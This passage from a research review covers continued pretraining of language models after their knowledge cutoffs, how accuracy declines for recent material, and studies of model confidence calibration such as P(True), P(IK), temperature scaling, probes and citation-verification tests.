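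Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, reported less forgetting, without deliberate replay. They continued pretraining six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters and from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, on web pages crawled after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Five of the six models improved on questions drawn from daily news, both from before the cutoff and from after it. Average scores on 13 general tests changed by no more than a point.

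Performance on earlier news improved because much of the text in the new crawls came from old pages collected again, which acted as unplanned replay. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these crawls were appearing for the first time.

The averages also hide many changes in both directions. On true-or-false questions about earlier news, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 went from wrong to right on 26% of the questions and from right to wrong on 9%. Across the six models, 8.5% to 13% of the answers to these questions went from right to wrong. Öncel and colleagues estimate that, over all their training runs, the models lost about 0.6 previously correct answers for each additional correct answer. Some of these losses are probably not forgetting, because a model that is guessing on a true-or-false question can easily flip its answer after any change to its parameters. Still, a user who relied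 on one of the lost answers could not tell from an improved average that it had changed.

Differences in what was measured help reconcile these results with *TiC-LM*. Li and colleagues updated their model 113 times and measured how well it predicted every word of old web pages, including obsolete formatting. When they measured only names in Wikipedia text, the performance of models trained without replay declined much less. Newer crawls still contain facts that people keep writing about, but not the formatting of 2014 web pages.

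### Is there a drop at the cutoff?

The phrase "knowledge cutoff" suggests that a model knows everything up to a date and nothing afterwards. Later measurements show a slope instead.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, pretrained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year of three web collections, the longest of which ran from 2013 to 2025. They tested every model on every year in its collection. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

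ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Some years' text is harder to predict than others', and subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test year corrects for this, as the control model did in Lazaridou et al. 2021. The remaining excess loss grew smoothly as the training and test years moved further apart. It grew faster when models were tested on years after their training data than on years before it, and later text is what people use models on in practice. Not all of this growth reflects change in the world, since the mix of subjects changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl began to cover many more sites.

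Finished models are harder to test because nobody can train a matching control for them. Thomas and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-5.6 dated questions, without search tools. On SCIDOCA, where the task is to choose the paper that belongs at each missing citation, scores fell as the papers got newer, from 2012 to 2025. On StreamingQA, which tests recall of news, scores rose with the date. The StreamingQA questions end in December 2020, years before GPT-5.6 came out, so the rise doesn't show that the models can answer questions about events after their cutoff. It may only mean that the web covers news from 2019 better than news from 2008. The decline on SCIDOCA is also ambiguous, because the prompt contains the title and abstract of every candidate paper, and recent papers may be harder to match.

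Older scores predict future scores less accurately than recent ones do, whether scores are rising or falling. Across 19 open-model configurations and 12 datasets, the latest year's score predicted the following year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years. It also better predicted which model would do better. A benchmark that pools ten years of questions into one score discards these year-by-year differences.

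The gradual decline in accuracy is clearest in medicine. Guan and colleagues grouped their questions by the year of the current guideline, from 2008 to 2026, and found that accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. They suggest this is because new guidelines are rare in the training data, while other papers have cited the older ones for years. A stated cutoff is therefore better understood as the latest date a model might have information about, and that information becomes sparser well before the cutoff.

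The models also did poorly at identifying when a recommendation had applied. Their accuracy on what superseded guidelines had recommended was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones. In another test, the researchers asked about the same recommendation for every year from 2000 to 2026, and GPT-5 switched its answers at the right year in about 4% of cases.

The medical results have no control, so later guidelines may simply be harder to answer questions about. The software benchmark uses functions that never changed as a control. Accuracy on these stayed flat across library versions, while accuracy on changed functions fell towards the newest releases, so the decline was not due to newer code being harder in general. Cipollone and colleagues also found that closeness to a model's cutoff did not explain the decline.

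Models do not do worse on every kind of question based on text from after their training cutoffs. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to turn theorems from recent mathematics and physics papers into problems that take at least five steps to solve. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on problems from papers published after their cutoffs. When the researchers instead blanked out words in the abstracts of papers from the same archive, most models did worse after the cutoff, by up to 5 points. Having seen an abstract helps a model fill in the blanks, whereas the problems mostly require reasoning from the information in the question.

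Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that scores over time cannot by themselves separate leaked questions from skill or from a model's legitimate knowledge of the period just before its cutoff. A fall in scores after the cutoff, commonly used as a sign that test questions leaked into the training data, is therefore not enough to show leakage. A steady score doesn't rule out leakage either, since the model may have been tested only on questions that didn't depend on recent facts.

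## Confidence on new tasks: Kadavath et al. 2022 and later tests

If a model makes more mistakes on new material, its users are safer when its confidence also falls. Kadavath et al. (2022) studied this with Anthropic language models that had 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all their tests used models straight from pretraining. They measured a model's confidence in multiple-choice options, in an answer it had just proposed, and in its ability to answer a question. They trained on one task and tested on others only for the third measure.

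### Lettered options

The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters and the model replied with a letter. This was true across BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and on question sets designed to be hard or misleading. The letters matter because a written answer can take many forms. A model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and neither figure alone shows how confident it is that the answer is George Washington.

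Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with "none of the above". Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help. To choose "none of the above", a model has to judge whether each of the other options is correct on its own, rather than just compare them. The change may have made a few questions ambiguous, but the researchers considered it sensible for the vast majority.

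### P(True): confidence in a proposed answer

Most questions don't come with options, so the researchers turned the model's own answer into a multiple-choice question. For example:

1. The prompt asks which planet is closest to the Sun, and the model answers "Venus".
2. A second prompt repeats the question, gives "Venus" as the proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The probability the model gives to (A) is P(True). If that is 0.2, the model puts a 20% chance on its answer being correct.

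Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be correct than the model's answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. The model also judged an answer better when the prompt first showed it several of its own answers. In the example, the second prompt might list "Mercury, Venus, Mercury, Mercury, Mars" and then ask about Venus. The improvement was large for short answers and smaller for code and worked solutions to maths problems.

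Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, but Kadavath and colleagues drew those examples at random from the test set, so the result isn't evidence of calibration under distributional shift. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This may be because the examples show the model roughly how often answers on that test are correct.

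### P(IK): confidence before answering

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. The researchers had the model answer each training question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If 20 answers were correct, the target was 20/30. They added an output to the model and fine-tuned the whole network so that this output predicted the target.

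Kadavath et al. trained one version only on TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and another on trivia, arithmetic, short Python programs and LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. Neither version trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The results are for the largest model. A lower Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) is better.

| Test | AUROC: trivia only | AUROC: four tasks | Brier: trivia only | Brier: four tasks |
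|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained version ranked questions even better than it did on trivia, but its probabilities were wrong, with a Brier score more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. For example, suppose a model can do half of a set of sums, and its P(IK) is 30% for those and 10% for the rest. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but the Brier score is (0.7² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time.

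The trivia-trained version was mostly underconfident on new tasks. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to almost everything, which explains a Brier score far worse than 0.25. Training on four tasks fixed this, but arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python were then no longer new. GSM8K is the only test in the table that was out-of-distribution for both versions. On GSM8K, training on four tasks improved the ranking and reduced the calibration error, but turned underconfidence into overconfidence. The GSM8K Brier scores need some caution because the model failed most of these problems, so a predictor can score well just by giving low probabilities.

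P(IK) did adapt to one kind of change from training, the addition of relevant information to the prompt. The training questions came without supporting documents, but when a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013 was accompanied by a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78%. Good hints for maths problems also raised P(IK). Misleading hints still raised it, though by less.

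### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A predictor could do well by learning which questions are hard in general, without learning anything about the model itself. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same design but different pretraining data. They looked at trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

| | Only A was right (650 questions) | Only B was right (826 questions) |
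|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Average P(IK) of model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher probabilities to the questions it could answer, but only by about 6 points. Even on questions they answered correctly, both put their chance of success below 50% on average. In a second experiment, each model was trained to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted its own successes better than model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two were equally good at predicting A's. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the individual model, and much of the rest could reflect how hard the questions are in general.

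Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, found that newer models can seem better at judging whether they know an answer than they are. They asked models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash said yes 96% of the time, and its claims matched its results on 90.7% of questions. But it answered 92.7% of questions correctly, so always saying yes would have produced more matches. The researchers therefore used an index that discounts a general tendency to say yes, where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate ability. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68, GPT-5.2 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.95.

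They also trained small open models to make more accurate claims. In each round, they created variants of a model by adding random noise to its parameters, then moved the model towards the variants whose answers and claims scored best. This raised the index for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 0.29 to 1.02. To check that the model wasn't just recognizing familiar subjects, they taught it invented facts before training it on claims about real trivia. Its claims about the invented facts also improved, although the training on claims hadn't included them. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the 2022 comparison, because a general sense of which trivia is easy shouldn't reveal which invented facts a model has learned.

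### Preference training and temperature

Before release, developers usually train a chatbot further on human preferences, rewarding the kinds of answers people rate highly. Pretraining teaches a model to give each possible next word a probability that matches how often it occurs, but preference training pushes the model towards whatever earns the most reward, so its probability tends to concentrate on a few responses. Kadavath and colleagues found that their preference-trained models appeared very badly calibrated.

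Their repair was to adjust the temperature, a single number T that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities. If z is the raw score the model computes for each option, then

p(option i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At T = 2.5, a 95% to 5% split between two options becomes about 76% to 24%. The preferred option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Setting T to 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three different tests, but Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could correct.

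Later work also found that a temperature chosen on one dataset may not suit another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open preference-trained models on multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last two columns show results for the paper's own method.

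| Model | No repair | Temperature from exam questions | Temperature from other data | Retrained on other data | Accuracy change from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 | −2.35 points |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 | +0.25 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 | −0.75 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 | −8.20 points |

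A temperature fitted to exam questions worked well on all four models, but fitting it to other data left two of them worse calibrated than with no correction. Jin and colleagues therefore retrained the models, rewarding them for spreading their probability more widely while still requiring them to fit the right answers. This reduced calibration error on every model without using any exam questions, but Mistral's accuracy fell sharply. The results for Llama and Mistral also varied noticeably between training runs. The method lowers confidence, so it suits overconfident models, whereas the trivia-trained P(IK) was underconfident.

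### Probes and agreement

Training P(IK) required fine-tuning the whole model. A method that needs less compute leaves the model unchanged and trains only a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it processes a question. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict the share of 100 sampled answers that would be correct, much as Kadavath et al. did in 2022. The table shows results for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH). Scores are the mean squared error between the predicted and actual shares, so a perfect probe would score 0.

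| Probe trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.155 |
| SimpleQA | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.534 | 0.451 |
| GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.604 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| MATH | 0.263 | 0.481 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Random confidence | 0.275 | 0.313 | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| *Model's accuracy* | *49%* | *2%* | *93%* | *90%* |

Probes transferred well between the two maths sets, but a probe trained on maths did far worse than random numbers on SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues conclude that probes generalize reasonably well within a subject but not consistently across subjects. As the last row shows, the model solves nearly all the GSM8K problems and almost none of the SimpleQA questions, so another explanation may be that a probe carries the success rate of its training questions over to new ones. This would also explain why the SimpleQA probe failed on TriviaQA,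 which covers the same subject but which the model answers correctly about half the time. A probe trained on both trivia and maths worked on both subjects but gave inconsistent results on general exams, which again suggests that wider training helps mostly with what it includes.

All of these methods need questions with known answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, instead had a model answer each calibration question twice and recorded only whether the two answers matched. They trained a predictor on many such pairs to estimate how likely the model was to repeat a given answer, and used that estimate as the confidence in the answer. Once trained, the predictor needs only one answer per question.

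Zollo and colleagues calibrated the agreement-based method on maths problems in some languages and tested it on others. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.076, compared with 0.135 for the probabilities the models gave to their own words. Between sets of factual questions, it was 0.157, compared with 0.290. Between two sets of maths problems, the method was barely better than the raw probabilities, at 0.095 compared with 0.101, and its error was about twice what it had been without a shift. The researchers acknowledge that agreement also can't reveal an error that a model makes every time.

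### Training a model to state its confidence

Current reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and developers can also train them to state their confidence in words. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state it twice, once before the working and once after the answer. The first figure should match the share of attempts at the problem that succeed, as P(IK) should. The second should reflect whether that particular answer is correct, as P(True) should. They trained the models only on maths problems with numerical answers. The tests included TriviaQA, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The table gives the ECE of the second figure.

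| Model | Maths (familiar) | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before | 0.208 | 0.419 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
| 7 billion parameters, after | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30 billion parameters, before | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| 30 billion parameters, after | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

The improvement carried over to all three new tests, a stronger result than Kadavath et al. reported for P(IK) in 2022. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets, both models were less well calibrated on those tests, so each figure needs the right target. Training the models only to get maths answers right also made their calibration worse on all three.

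On SimpleQA, the models answered only about 5% of questions correctly, and the larger one was still overconfident by roughly 40 points (calibration error 0.399).

On GPQA, training improved the smaller model's calibration but not its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, the reverse of what happened to P(IK) on arithmetic. Its AUROC was 0.584 before training and 0.585 after. Its Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have had if it had stated its average accuracy, 38%, as its confidence every time. The larger model's AUROC was 0.731, so its confidence was somewhat useful for deciding which answers to check.

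### Judging citations newer than the model

A model that has never come across a paper may treat that as evidence that the paper doesn't exist. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested this in *HALLMARK* by giving models real and invented references, mostly in machine learning, and asking which were genuine.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were well calibrated on references to papers from 2021 to 2023, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.041 and 0.052. GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.202. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ECE of the four, 0.297, even though it wrongly rejected only 5% of the real papers, fewer than any other model.

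The researchers then tested the models on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent for the older models to have seen. GPT-5.1's rate of wrongly rejecting real papers rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. In a list of 1,000 recent references with 20 invented ones, it would wrongly reject about 740 real papers. Eight of the twelve models wrongly rejected between 59.5% and 88.7% of the recent papers. The rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 barely changed, at 12.0% and 7.3%. But these two models had among the latest training data and may have seen the papers, so their results aren't clear evidence that they handle unfamiliar papers well.

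Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected 43% of the real papers from 2021 to 2023 when it had access to a reference-checking tool, more than three times its rate without the tool. Models with such tools tended to reject a paper as soon as one lookup found no match, although each database is missing many real papers.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In a smaller test with four models and four versions of the prompt, wording alone changed a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 points, as much as the shift to newer papers did for GPT-5.1. The models' ranking hardly changed, so it is more reliable than any single rate. Reminding models of their training cutoff reduced false alarms, mostly because the models then declined to judge. Declining is arguably the right response when a model can't have seen a paper and can't look it up.
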